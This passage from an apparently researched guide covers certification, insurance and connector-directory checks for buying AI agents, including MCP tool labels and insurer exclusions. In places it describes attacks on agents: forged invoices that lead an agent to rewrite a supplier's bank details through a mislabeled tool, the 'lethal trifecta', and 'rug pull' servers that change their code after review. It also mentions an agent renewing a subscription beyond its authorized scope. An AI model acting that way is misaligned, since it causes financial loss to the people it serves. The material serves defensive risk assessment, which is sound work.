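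AIUC's founders argue that selling insurance gives them a reason to certify strictly, because AIUC itself would bear losses on the agents it certifies. A rating agency, by contrast, doesn't have to repay investors when a bond it rated too generously fails. In *AIUC $40m*, the commentator Neely (2026) argues more broadly that an underwriter who includes jailbreaks and data leaks in the price of a policy will discipline companies faster than any framework document.

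How well this works depends on how much AIUC stands to lose. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's business, including contingent commission, and doesn't carry the full risk. Contingent commission usually rises when claims are low, so AIUC would have some reason to avoid certifying dangerous agents. But losing part of a commission costs much less than paying the claim. The incentive is also weaker for harms that the policies don't cover and for certified suppliers that buy no policy.

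AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests miss a type of attack, every certified agent may be vulnerable to it. A buyer planning to give an agent access to payments therefore has good reason to pay for at least one test by a firm that neither AIUC nor the supplier chose.

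### What happened with older certificates

Website trust seals show how a certificate can attract untrustworthy applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites that had a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with other sites. He used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

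Edelman attributes this to TRUSTe giving out seals without much checking. A dubious site could get one easily and had more to gain from it than a site people already trusted. AIUC-1 should be less vulnerable to this because an agent has to go through technical tests and an audit, but the protection would weaken if suppliers could pass by choosing a narrow scope or a lenient auditor. Repeating Edelman's comparison with incident records for certified and uncertified agents would test this, but AIUC-1 is too new for there to be many incidents to compare.

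The payment-card industry is a closer comparison, because its security standard, PCI DSS, sets out specific technical controls. Verizon investigates breaches and also assesses companies against the standard. In 2015 it reported that, in ten years of investigations, it had found no company that was fully compliant when it was breached.

This finding is consistent with the controls being useful, but it can't show how many breaches they prevented. The same Verizon report found that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing an assessment, so most companies, breached or not, would have failed on a randomly chosen day. Investigators also look harder for failings after a breach than an assessor does in an ordinary year. The finding is better evidence that passing an annual assessment doesn't keep a company compliant.

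In September 2013, assessors certified that the American retailer Target met the card security standard. About two months later, attackers began stealing the details of some 40 million payment cards. They had entered Target's network with credentials stolen from one of its suppliers, a refrigeration contractor.

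## Asking the supplier for insurance

A certificate doesn't oblige anyone to pay when a certified agent fails, so a buyer may also ask the supplier to carry insurance. The policy might pay for a loss, and the insurer might check the supplier's controls before issuing it. But an insurer may also sell cover after asking almost nothing about the agent, or inspect the agent closely and then exclude the loss the buyer fears most.

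### How a supplier's policy pays a buyer

First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, while liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes to others. If the supplier's invoice agent sends the buyer's money to a thief, the supplier's liability insurer will pay only if the supplier is legally responsible for the buyer's loss, and only up to the amount the supplier owes.

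That amount may be small. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap the company's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Other providers of large models offer comparable terms. Suppose the invoice agent's supplier uses the same clause, the buyer pays $60,000 a year, and the agent loses $500,000. The supplier owes at most $60,000, so even a $10 million policy would leave the buyer at least $440,000 short. A buyer therefore has to negotiate the contract's liability cap as well as the policy limit.

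The supplier may also deny that it owes anything. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a likely dispute in which the customer blames the agent's developer, and the developer answers that the customer misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. The buyer's permission settings and logs would become evidence. A buyer whose payment system enforced a daily cap would be in a better position than one who gave the agent an unlimited token.

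A buyer can avoid both problems by taking out its own first-party cover, which doesn't depend on proving that the supplier was at fault.

### How an insurer's checks could reduce risk

An insurer that must pay for an agent's failures has a reason to look for weaknesses before covering it. It can refuse to cover a dangerous agent, require changes, or charge less for a safer one. When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the company's policy prices would reflect how safe the insured system was. A supplier could then save money by making its agent safer.

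This works only if the insurer can tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. CSIS considers telling them apart the market's most basic problem, because insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the controls customers describe exist. In mid-2025, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market about AI risk. It found that most answers rested on opinion, partly because underwriters, who decide whether to offer cover and at what price, collected little data on customers' use of AI.

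Poor information causes two problems in insurance. A company may take less care once someone else will pay for its mistakes (moral hazard). The companies with the riskiest agents also have the most reason to buy cover, and if the insurer can't identify them, it has to charge everyone more, so careful companies may drop out (adverse selection).

### Exclusions in ordinary policies

Many business insurance policies predate AI agents and don't mention them. Insurers call any protection these policies happen to give "silent" cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that the vast majority of the risk from agents falls under such policies, and that insurers have not priced it. AIUC staff led the report, with contributors from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies.

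Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are less worried about this. They argue that several kinds of liability insurance already cover AI-related losses without mentioning AI, and they expect policies written for AI to grow as cyber insurance did. But this unstated cover lasts only until the insurer adds an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy.

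According to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for commercial general liability policies in January 2026. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and property damage. A payment to the wrong account is neither, so the exclusion may make little difference to the buyer of an invoice agent.

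Exclusions in professional liability policies matter more because these policies pay when a company's service or software causes a client financial loss. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that the insurer Berkley introduced the first "absolute" AI exclusion in several specialty liability lines. According to CSIS, one Berkley filing bars cover for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including any product that incorporates it. The insurer could therefore refuse a claim because someone alleged that AI was involved. A professional policy with that clause would be of little use to a supplier in a dispute over its own AI agent.

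More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved over 80% of insurers' requests. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. These figures don't show how many companies have lost cover, since an insurer can file an exclusion and not use it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply the one it filed. But an insurer with an approved exclusion can add it at the next renewal. In July, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

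Insurers can also cover AI losses but pay much less for them by setting a sub-limit, which is a lower maximum for one kind of loss within the policy's overall limit. Sub-limits are easier to overlook than exclusions because the policy still appears to cover AI.

Marsh, a large insurance broker, objects to broad AI exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, told investors in October that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said that AI often changes an existing risk and that insurers will find it impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss.

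Suppose a thief sends a forged invoice, the agent matches it to a real order, and a clerk mistakenly approves the payment. Fraud, the agent's mistake and human error all contributed to the loss. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry’s AI Blind Spot*, warns that a broad exclusion could let the insurer reject a claim for this loss just because an AI tool was involved, even if human error was the main cause.

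Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it gains if insurers keep offering cover. Its point about mixed causes is still good, especially for companies that use agents in ordinary work. Doyle also mentioned "very limited claim activity to date". Insurers therefore have little evidence that they need broad exclusions, but also little data for setting a price.

### Policies written for AI agents

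In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced the first policy for such agents based on AIUC-1 certification. Its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, and the results were meant to give insurers the data they needed. The company gives the example of an agent telling a customer something incorrect. It did not publish the insurer's name, the exclusions or the limit. AIUC offers up to $50 million per policyholder, according to CSIS, but ElevenLabs may have bought less.

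A customer that builds an agent on ElevenLabs' platform shouldn't assume that the policy covers it. ElevenLabs describes such agents as up to 75% of the way to certification, so the customer still has to certify its own agent.

Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized American businesses, which it announced in November 2026 and will sell from January 1, 2027, comes closer to the invoice example. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy covers an "AI Incident". This includes an attacker manipulating an AI tool, or the tool exceeding its authorized scope, acting without required approval, exposing data without authorization or failing to operate within established controls.

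After such an incident, the policy may pay for:

- investigating and containing the incident
- money lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or failed controls, if the company can't recover it
- AI usage charges that an agent runs up in a loop, or that a thief runs up with stolen credentials
- legal defense and damages when other people bring claims

*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports one of Cowbell's own scenarios. An accounts-payable agent misreads approval statuses and releases payments without a person's sign-off, including duplicates and payments for canceled orders. One of the suppliers goes into liquidation, so the company can't recover all the money.

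Two of the triggers depend on rules the policyholder has set. In OpenAI's example of the unauthorized subscription renewal, every technical check allowed the payment. If the company's written rules had let the agent pay invoices but not make new commitments, the company could argue that the agent exceeded its authorized scope. If the only rules were an approved-vendor list and a payment limit, the insurer could reply that the agent had obeyed them. Clear written limits would help the company make a claim as well as prevent the loss, though the result would depend on the policy's exact wording.

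Cowbell didn't include the policy's limits in its announcement. Cowbell will sell it on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state regulators haven't approved the policy's wording and that state guarantee funds won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

Other policies suit different kinds of AI. CSIS reports that Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover for problems such as false outputs and poor performance. Munich Re's aiSure pays when a system performs below a level that the insurer and customer agreed in advance. That level is easier to define for a document reader with a known error rate than for an agent that might improvise. An AI add-on from AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not users of outside services such as ChatGPT, so it could exclude many companies that buy agents.

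### Claims about cover and actual policy terms

An insurer's advertising may differ from what it has agreed to pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these 461, 52.7% were claims of cover, 19.7% were exclusions and 27.5% were silent or unclear.

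The study may make cover look more generous than it is. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if the insurer's public description named it or used words broad enough to include it. They write that a count based on the contracts would be substantially lower. AIUC had the broadest published position, with 44 of the 55 threats counted as covered, but it might not pay claims for all 44.

No insurance product expressly covered what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Leung and colleagues conclude that buying AI insurance is no substitute for removing one of the three.

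In a brochure for its existing cyber policy, Cowbell (2026) warns that its scenarios are illustrative and that only the issued policy determines cover. A buyer should also treat the accounts-payable scenario as an illustration until they have read the new policy.

Security companies also publish their own readings of insurance contracts. Kovrr claims that the ISO exclusion is broad enough to apply to AI embedded in ordinary software. That may prove correct, but Leung and colleagues found that the published wording directly captured only three of their 55 threats, while acknowledging that a broader reading would capture more. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* adds that broad wording doesn't necessarily settle what is covered. Buyers can use a vendor's article to prepare questions for their broker, but shouldn't rely on it to determine what a policy covers.

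### What underwriters ask

Underwriters have started to ask about the conditions that the earlier sections describe. Cowbell uses three AI-specific factors, which it calls observability, autonomy and governance. Bacudo explains that they cover how a business monitors its AI tools, what authority the tools have, and what controls apply to their use. For an invoice agent, these roughly correspond to its logs, its permissions, and rules such as human confirmation.

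Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, according to CSIS. In IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, the insurance educator Panos Leledakis describes colleagues who consider whether a company has an AI usage policy, how it controls access to data, and whether it trains its staff.

These accounts describe topics but don't specify which answers are acceptable. An underwriter might refuse to cover an agent that can make unlimited payments, charge more for it, or only record the answer. Useful questions about an invoice agent would include how much it can pay before a person intervenes, which system enforces that limit, who can change it, and whether the logs record what the approver saw. If an underwriter asked only about "human oversight", a firm that examines 300 unusual payments and one that approves everything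 would both say they have it.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to agree on minimum standards for agents, including least-privilege limits on the tools and data that agents reach through MCP. They also recommend that insurers run or require tests of the agent, and use existing audit reports to speed up their reviews. This would increase demand for AIUC's certificates, but it would give underwriters better evidence than a customer's own answers.

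Logs matter after a loss too. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the company that provides the underlying model, because one such failure could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. To apply that exclusion, an insurer would need records that trace the error to its source. A policyholder would want the same records as evidence that the error came from elsewhere, such as a faulty connector.

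*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing insurance from records of an agent's behavior. Its method estimates losses based on what the agent does, where a company deploys it, and how much the customer has at stake. The startup Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents as they work, block bad calls, and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that can block a payment no longer depends on the customer's description of its controls, but it also becomes another outside company with access to the customer's systems.

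For now, underwriters may be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey where nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another where only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

### Reading the policy

Suppliers often send a one-page certificate of insurance, which may show the overall limit but omit the most important clauses. The buyer should ask for the full policy, including its endorsements (attached pages that add or remove cover).

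The buyer should first look for exclusions that mention AI, algorithms, models or automated decisions. The insurer Chubb suggests asking whether an exclusion applies even if AI is only part of the cause. The buyer should also check for an exclusion for failures by the model provider, since most suppliers build their agents on another company's model.

A policy's definitions can remove cover without mentioning AI. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that insurers are considering whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of a cyber attacker. CSIS notes that a policy covering the acts of a "user", defined as an employee or contractor, may not cover an agent's acts.

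A policy may also have a lower limit for losses involving AI. Suppose the supplier has a $1 million policy with a $100,000 sub-limit for these losses. If the invoice agent lost $500,000 in an hour, as in the earlier example, and the supplier accepted full responsibility, the insurer would pay only $100,000. The supplier would have to pay the other $400,000 itself, which a small startup might be unable to do.

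Other customers' claims may also use up the limit. Many policies have an aggregate limit, the most the insurer will pay for all claims in a year. If the same flaw cost ten customers $500,000 each, a $1 million aggregate limit would cover an average of $100,000 per customer, even without an AI sub-limit.

The table assumes that the buyer has its own first-party policy with a $100,000 limit for AI losses and a $25,000 retention. The retention is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays and the insurer subtracts before applying the limit.

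| Loss in the invoice example | Insurer pays | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000: one day at the daily cap, with daily review | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| $500,000: one hour with no cap | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| $800,000: 20 days at the daily cap, with no review until the end | $100,000 | $700,000 |

Going from no cap to a daily cap with daily review reduces the buyer's share from $400,000 to $25,000. That $375,000 saving is far more than the policy could pay for an AI loss.

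The buyer also needs to know who is insured, because a policy in the supplier's name protects the supplier. The buyer can ask the supplier to add it as an "additional insured", but that status often covers only claims others make against the buyer, not money taken from the buyer's own account. The buyer may need crime insurance to cover that loss, and CSIS reports that most enterprises don't carry it. Chubb notes that one AI incident can involve several policies, including cyber, crime and professional liability, so the buyer should compare the supplier's policy with its own to find the gaps.

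Finally, the buyer should look for conditions that could void the cover or let the insurer refuse a claim. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* compared three early cyber policies and found that all excluded losses caused by a failure to take reasonable steps to maintain and upgrade security. If an application for AI insurance states that a person approves every payment above $5,000, turning off that check could put a later claim at risk.

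Changes to the agent can have the same effect. The supplier in the certification example added payment and bank-detail tools on October 20. If the insurer had agreed in June to cover an agent that only prepared drafts, the buyer should ask for written confirmation that the policy covers the new tools. Otherwise the buyer may discover after a theft that the insurer had priced the policy for an agent without them.

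### Whether insurers improve security

Insurers often claim to make their customers safer, and cyber insurance is the closest test of that claim. Their easiest example to cite is multi-factor login, which cyber insurers came to treat as a minimum requirement. Users must give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password.

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial Microsoft accounts that had shown suspicious activity. It found that multi-factor login protected them significantly better than a password alone, and that dedicated authentication apps worked better than text messages. The researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells such products.

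This supports the insurers' choice of control but doesn't measure their influence. Companies might have adopted multi-factor login anyway because of attacks, regulation or customer pressure. To isolate the insurers' effect, a study would have to compare the security and claims of similar companies with and without the requirement.

Even Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to take a larger role, say that the requirement came late. They argue that earlier minimum standards might have lessened the surge in ransomware (attacks that lock a company's data until it pays) that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. When competition is strong, an insurer that demands better security can lose customers to one that doesn't.

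In a harsher 2025 study that CSIS summarizes, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, kept their security requirements shallow and enforced them inconsistently. The insurers may also have helped finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms. CSIS accepts much of this criticism and blames the insurers' inability to see inside their customers' systems.

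Claims data could show which controls prevent losses, but cyber insurers mostly didn't share theirs. It took until 2021 for several large insurers to form a company to share data. The data would also have to include losses that insurance didn't pay for. Trout and colleagues cite a finding that, among businesses with cyber insurance, policies cover only 28% of losses in the average breach.

Anesthesia is a more hopeful precedent. American malpractice insurers and anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims and used them to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices got premium cuts of 15–25%. According to Trout and colleagues, the death rate among patients fell tenfold between the 1970s and the 1990s, to 1 in 100,000. Other medical improvements probably contributed, but the project had a shared record of what had gone wrong, which cyber insurance lacked.

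Insurers could come to require least privilege for agents, as they came to require multi-factor login for cyber insurance, but they will find it harder to verify. An insurer can test whether a login page requires a second factor, but to judge whether an agent has too much access, the insurer has to know the agent's tasks, which may change with every request.

The existing cyber checklist may also be the wrong one. Hinton reports that Erin Kenneally, a specialist in AI insurance, classified 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 by whether a standard cyber control would have prevented or materially reduced the harm. She found no applicable control for 329 of them (about 92%) and partial help for the other 28.

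Kenneally has a commercial interest in this result because she runs DLTASKOP, which aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk. She had already argued in *Artificial Insurance* that conventional insurance controls fit AI poorly, and she classified the incidents herself, so a second researcher might have judged some cases differently. The sample leaves out attacks that standard controls stopped, because these rarely become public incidents. It also includes harms such as discrimination and false statements, which login checks aren't meant to prevent.

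Security controls can therefore still be useful for agents, despite the 92% figure. The controls she considered, such as multi-factor login and software updates, keep intruders out or detect them, but they can't establish whether an agent with valid access should make a particular payment. A payment cap or a check on a new bank account can stop some payments the agent shouldn't make. If an insurer asks a supplier only about logins and software updates, the buyer learns very little about the agent from the insurer's willingness to sell a policy.

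## What AI platforms check before listing a tool

Certificates and insurance mostly concern an agent's supplier, but the agent may also use other companies' tools, which a buyer may find in an AI platform's directory. A listing is evidence that the tool met the platform's published rules when the platform last checked it. Many of those rules concern what the developer declares about the tool. The platform doesn't know which records a company will open to the tool, so it can't judge whether that access is safe.

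A listing in the official MCP registry means even less, because developers write the entries themselves. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly selected 400 servers from the registry that users install on their own machines, and tried each one once. Only 195 completed the opening exchange with a client. Another 53 needed credentials, two were unavailable, and 150 failed, some perhaps for temporary reasons.

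### Three sets of rules

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a public directory of connectors for their assistants. Windows keeps a registry on each computer that lists the MCP servers agents there can use.

| | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory | Windows registry (preview) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verified contact details; the developer must own or control the services the connector calls | Identity check on the person or business named as publisher | A package signed with a certificate that Windows trusts |
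| Permissions | Separate tools for reading and writing; no money transfers | Tools should return only the data a request needs | A separate user account; access to the user's folders only if the package declares it and the user agrees |
| Labels | Read-only or destructive | Read-only, destructive and open-world | None among the documented requirements |
| Testing | Automatic scan for every listing; a functional test of each tool for a Verified one | The developer's test cases, plus possible automated scans or manual review | None among the documented requirements |
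| Changes after review | Ongoing reviews | Repeated scans of tool definitions | Tool list fixed in the package |

Anthropic rejects any tool that can both read and change data. Its example is a catch-all tool that takes the type of request as an input, so it can either look up a record or delete it. No single label fits such a tool, because "read-only" would be false for deletions and "destructive" could trigger a needless warning at every lookup. Splitting it into one tool that reads data and another that changes it also lets a company give its agent only the one that reads.

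Anthropic's directory policy bars connectors that transfer money, cryptocurrency or other financial assets, unless Anthropic gives written permission. This keeps some of the riskiest tools out of the directory, but companies may still want them. For example, a company with an invoice agent running on Claude could get a purchase-order lookup from the directory, but it would probably have to add its own connector for payments. Anthropic wouldn't have reviewed that connector, even though it could do more harm than the lookup.

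When a developer submits a server, Anthropic automatically scans it for compliance with its policies and, by default, lists it as a Community connector. Some connectors then go through a slower Verified review, in which reviewers test whether each tool works. An automated process selects these connectors from listings flagged as highly useful to Claude's users, so a connector with dangerous permissions but a small audience might never be reviewed this way. Testing whether a tool works is also different from looking for ways to attack it. Tools run the same way whether the connector is labeled Community or Verified.

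Under its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI rejects a submission unless the developer has verified the personal or business name it will publish under. This gives a buyer someone to pursue if the tool causes harm, though a verified business can still write careless code. Reviewers must also be able to connect to the server, with a demo account if it needs one, and the developer's test cases must produce correct results. OpenAI says only that it "may" scan a submission automatically or review it by hand, so a listing doesn't show that a person examined the tool.

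OpenAI requires accurate values for three labels:

- Read-only means that the tool only retrieves data. A tool that sends a message, starts a job or even writes a log entry doesn't qualify.
- Destructive means that the tool can cause an irreversible outcome, even if it does so only in some modes or as a side effect.
- Open-world means that the tool reaches the public internet or outside parties, and not just a private account or workspace.

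### Which Windows rules are in force

Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (May 2025) listed five requirements for a server to appear in the Windows registry. The developer would have to sign the code, give the package an identity, declare the privileges the server needs, and keep its tool definitions fixed while it runs. The server's interfaces would also have to undergo security testing. Microsoft warned that the list could change.

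Four of the five requirements now appear in some form in Microsoft's documentation, which still describes a pre-release product. To run in containment, a server needs a package with an identity, and Windows installs such packages only if they are signed with a trusted certificate. The package must include a manifest, a file describing its contents, with a fixed list of tools. A server that needs access to the user's files must declare which folders it needs. The documented requirements do not include the fifth, security testing.

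Containment means the server runs in a separate Windows session under its own user account. By default it can't reach the user's files, credentials or open applications, but it can use the internet. If a server requests file access and the user agrees, the permission goes to the application the user is working in, and every MCP server used by that application receives the same access. A user who lets a document-search server read a folder of contracts therefore also gives access to an unrelated weather server in the same application, which could send the contracts over the internet.

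Users can get around these rules. Microsoft keeps servers without a package identity out of the registry unless the user turns on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors". Users can also register a remote server by hand with one command containing its web address. According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), IT administrators can choose a stricter or looser policy for each group of machines, so a company's computers may not all apply the same rules.

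The feature has also reached few ordinary users. In March 2026, Origin's *ODR* (2026), an analysis by a security research team, found it only in two preview versions of Windows, behind a setting for experimental features. Microsoft has since released a related product, Microsoft Execution Containers, which restricts the files and network destinations an agent can use. It became generally available in October, according to *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026). Developers and administrators set the restrictions (*Microsoft Execution Containers*), so a company can use the product to contain an agent whether or not the agent's tools come from the registry.

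### From the developer's label to the user's prompt

A label is a value that the developer writes into a tool's definition. Suppose a developer labels a connector's tool for deleting old supplier records as destructive. When a client requests the list of tools, the server sends this label with the tool's name and description. In OpenAI's review, a scan copies the label into the submission, and the developer has to explain why it matches what the tool does. In Claude, a destructive label can make the application request the user's approval before each call, while a tool labeled read-only can run without it. The user's settings, the organization's settings and the conversation's permission setting can change either behavior.

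Now suppose the connector also has a tool that looks up suppliers and replaces the stored bank account number with the one on the latest invoice. The developer thinks of it as a lookup tool and labels it read-only. An agent processing a forged invoice calls the tool, the application skips the confirmation prompt, and the thief's account number goes into the supplier's record. Later payments to that supplier go to the thief, even if a clerk approves each one.

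Leaving the label out would have been safer in this case. The project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), says clients should assume an unlabeled tool can make destructive changes, which would normally lead to a prompt. It also calls every label a hint and requires clients to distrust labels from servers they don't trust. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

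Many applications don't use the labels. In 39 of the 41 open-source applications and software kits that Yao and colleagues examined, labeling a tool destructive made no difference, because the software either asked the user about such calls anyway or never asked. OpenAI's Codex CLI does use the labels to decide whether to ask, and the code editor VS Code skips its prompt for tools labeled read-only. A company therefore needs to know how its application treats labels before relying on them.

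### Who checks the labels and how often they are right

Missing labels are easy to find automatically. According to an older Anthropic help page, they account for 30% of rejections. To find a wrong label, someone has to know what the tool does. OpenAI lists mismatched labels as a common reason for rejection, and Anthropic's Verified reviewers can notice them when testing each tool. Neither company's rules include a figure for how many wrong labels get through.

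Outside those directories, many tools have no labels. Afsar found no labels on 58.8% of the 2,766 tools offered by the servers that started, and each server had labeled either all of its tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted labels on 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official registry. They found at least one label on 74% of the tools, but one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and had labeled all of them. Without that publisher, the share fell to 52.8%. Only 3.1% of all the tools were labeled destructive. They read the labels without running the tools, so they could not tell how many labels were correct.

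Yao and colleagues come closest to measuring how accurate the labels are. They calculated that if every application asked for confirmation unless a label declared the tool safe, the share of their pairings of tools and applications in which nothing requires a person's approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining pairings involve destructive tools labeled read-only or non-destructive. Across all 41 applications and software kits, the figure rises to at least 10.6% when the researchers include destructive tools that their search program missed.

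These figures may count some correct labels as wrong. AI models decided which tools were destructive, and when two people checked a sample, they judged a few of those actions reversible or harmless. The tools studied also came from the open registry, so the error rate in Anthropic's or OpenAI's directory could be lower. Relying on labels this way would also mean many more prompts. Among tools that the search program flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairings in which the user has to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The extra prompts would add to the fatigue that makes people approve harmful actions.

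A label can also be right under one definition of "destructive" and wrong under another. Anthropic wants a destructive label on tools that modify or delete data, while the Model Context Protocol guidance is to mark tools that only add data as non-destructive. A tool that adds a line to an existing invoice could fall under either rule. OpenAI's test is whether the outcome is irreversible, so sending an email would count as destructive even though it deletes nothing.

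Written descriptions can also leave out what a tool does. In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the documentation of 10,240 MCP servers with a language model's summaries of their code. For about 13% of the servers, the documentation covered less than 80% of the functions in the code. One server was documented as offering read-only access to GitHub but contained a function for changing user information. The documentation of another server, for a stock-trading service, omitted the functions that place and cancel orders.

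A low score doesn't prove that a server is dangerous, since the developer may have written a short description. A marketplace's "official" category didn't guarantee a good match. Of its 41 servers, 14 (34%) scored below 80%, though the group is small.

### Tools that change after review

A developer can pass review with a harmless tool and then replace it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls this a "rug pull" and notes that clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

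OpenAI's repeated scans deal with part of this problem. If a listed connector gains a tool that edits suppliers' bank details, OpenAI withholds the tool from users until it passes automated checks. If the developer changes the description or labels of an existing tool, users keep the old definition until the new one passes. But if the developer rewrites a lookup tool's code so that it also edits bank details, without changing its definition, the scan won't detect the change. OpenAI keeps a copy of the definition but not of the server's code, and changes to the code take effect immediately. The tool would then break OpenAI's rule that labels must match behavior, but someone would have to notice and report it.

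The fixed tool list on Windows has a similar limit. It prevents a server from adding tools while running, but a contained server can still use the internet, so a listed tool's output may depend on a remote service that can change at any time.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measured how often entries in the official MCP registry change, using 120 snapshots taken over 89 days. Within 30 days, about 11.9% of entries had changed, and 3.3% had a new description. At those rates, a company with 200 connectors would see about 24 changed entries and 7 new descriptions in a month. Bharti tracked only the registry entries, so the tools' behavior could have changed more or less often.

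The daily rate of change gives a misleading picture. In a typical interval, 1.47% of entries changed per day, which would suggest that

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 36%

of them change within a month. The real figure is a third of that, because the same servers change again and again. The most active 5% made 61% of the changes.

A server's past activity is a poor guide to whether its description will change next. Bharti estimates that a company able to recheck 5% of servers would catch only about 10% of those with new descriptions if it rechecked only those active servers, partly because about half of the description changes come from servers new to the registry. Bharti recommends storing a digital fingerprint of each description and rechecking whenever the fingerprint changes, as well as rechecking the whole list periodically.

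For comparison, Google requires an outside security assessment for some ordinary apps. The rule, announced in 2018, covers apps that request the most sensitive account data, such as the contents of a Gmail inbox, and pass it through their own servers. The assessment includes attempts to break into the app, so it can find weaknesses that a check of labels would miss. But the developer pays for it, and the fee, which Google initially put at $15,000 to $75,000 or more, can drive out small developers whose apps are safe. Testing whether the rule reduces harm would require comparing data leaks from assessed apps with leaks from similar apps that didn't need an assessment.

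### Connectors that never enter a directory

Companies can also connect an agent to a server that isn't in any directory. OpenAI tells developers to use a custom connection for private tools, and Anthropic offers custom connectors on its paid plans. This suits a company's own tools, because the company can read the code and correct the labels. Model Context Protocol suggests that a company could base its policy on labels from internal servers, but should treat labels from an unknown server as information at best.

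A custom connection can also lead to another company's server, and then the buyer has to check it. The buyer can create a test account with made-up records, call each tool, and compare what changed with the tool's label. The median server in Afsar's sample had eight tools, so at ten minutes per tool this would take about 80 minutes. The buyer can then save a fingerprint of the tool definitions and suspend the connector if they change. It should also repeat the test from time to time, because the code can change while the definitions stay the same. A malicious server could pass every test, so the connector's credentials still need to be as narrow as its task allows.

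## When someone else's agent asks for access

A company can also receive requests from outside agents. Suppose a customer's personal agent, an AI agent that acts for one user, tries to look up a delivery in a paper supplier's order system. The supplier didn't choose the model, can't see the agent's instructions and has no contract with the agent's developer, so it controls only how its own server responds.

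A customer's agent often logs in with the customer's password. It can then do anything the customer can, and the company may not be able to tell the two apart. *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, the website of a new standard called Personal Agent Protocol, describes this as "all or nothing", because the company either blocks the agent or lets it act as the customer. Companies also have options between these extremes.

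| Choice | What the customer's agent could do at the paper supplier | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing, if the supplier detects it | An agent that hides behind the customer's password gets full access |
| Allow reading only | Look up deliveries and invoices | Disclosure of prices and addresses |
| Allow actions that a person confirms | Place an order once the customer approves it | The customer approves a bad order |
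| Admit agents that meet a published standard | Whatever the supplier offers such agents and the customer grants | An agent that meets the standard misuses its access |

An owner can combine these. The supplier might require a standard way of signing in, let any agent that uses it read its data, and ask for confirmation of every order.

### What banks and brokers decided

Several large American financial firms announced or explained their choices about outside agents' access in October 2026. On October 13, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that letting in "just any outside agent" was too risky for the bank and its clients. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the bank turns away third-party agents it detects trying to enter accounts with customers' credentials.

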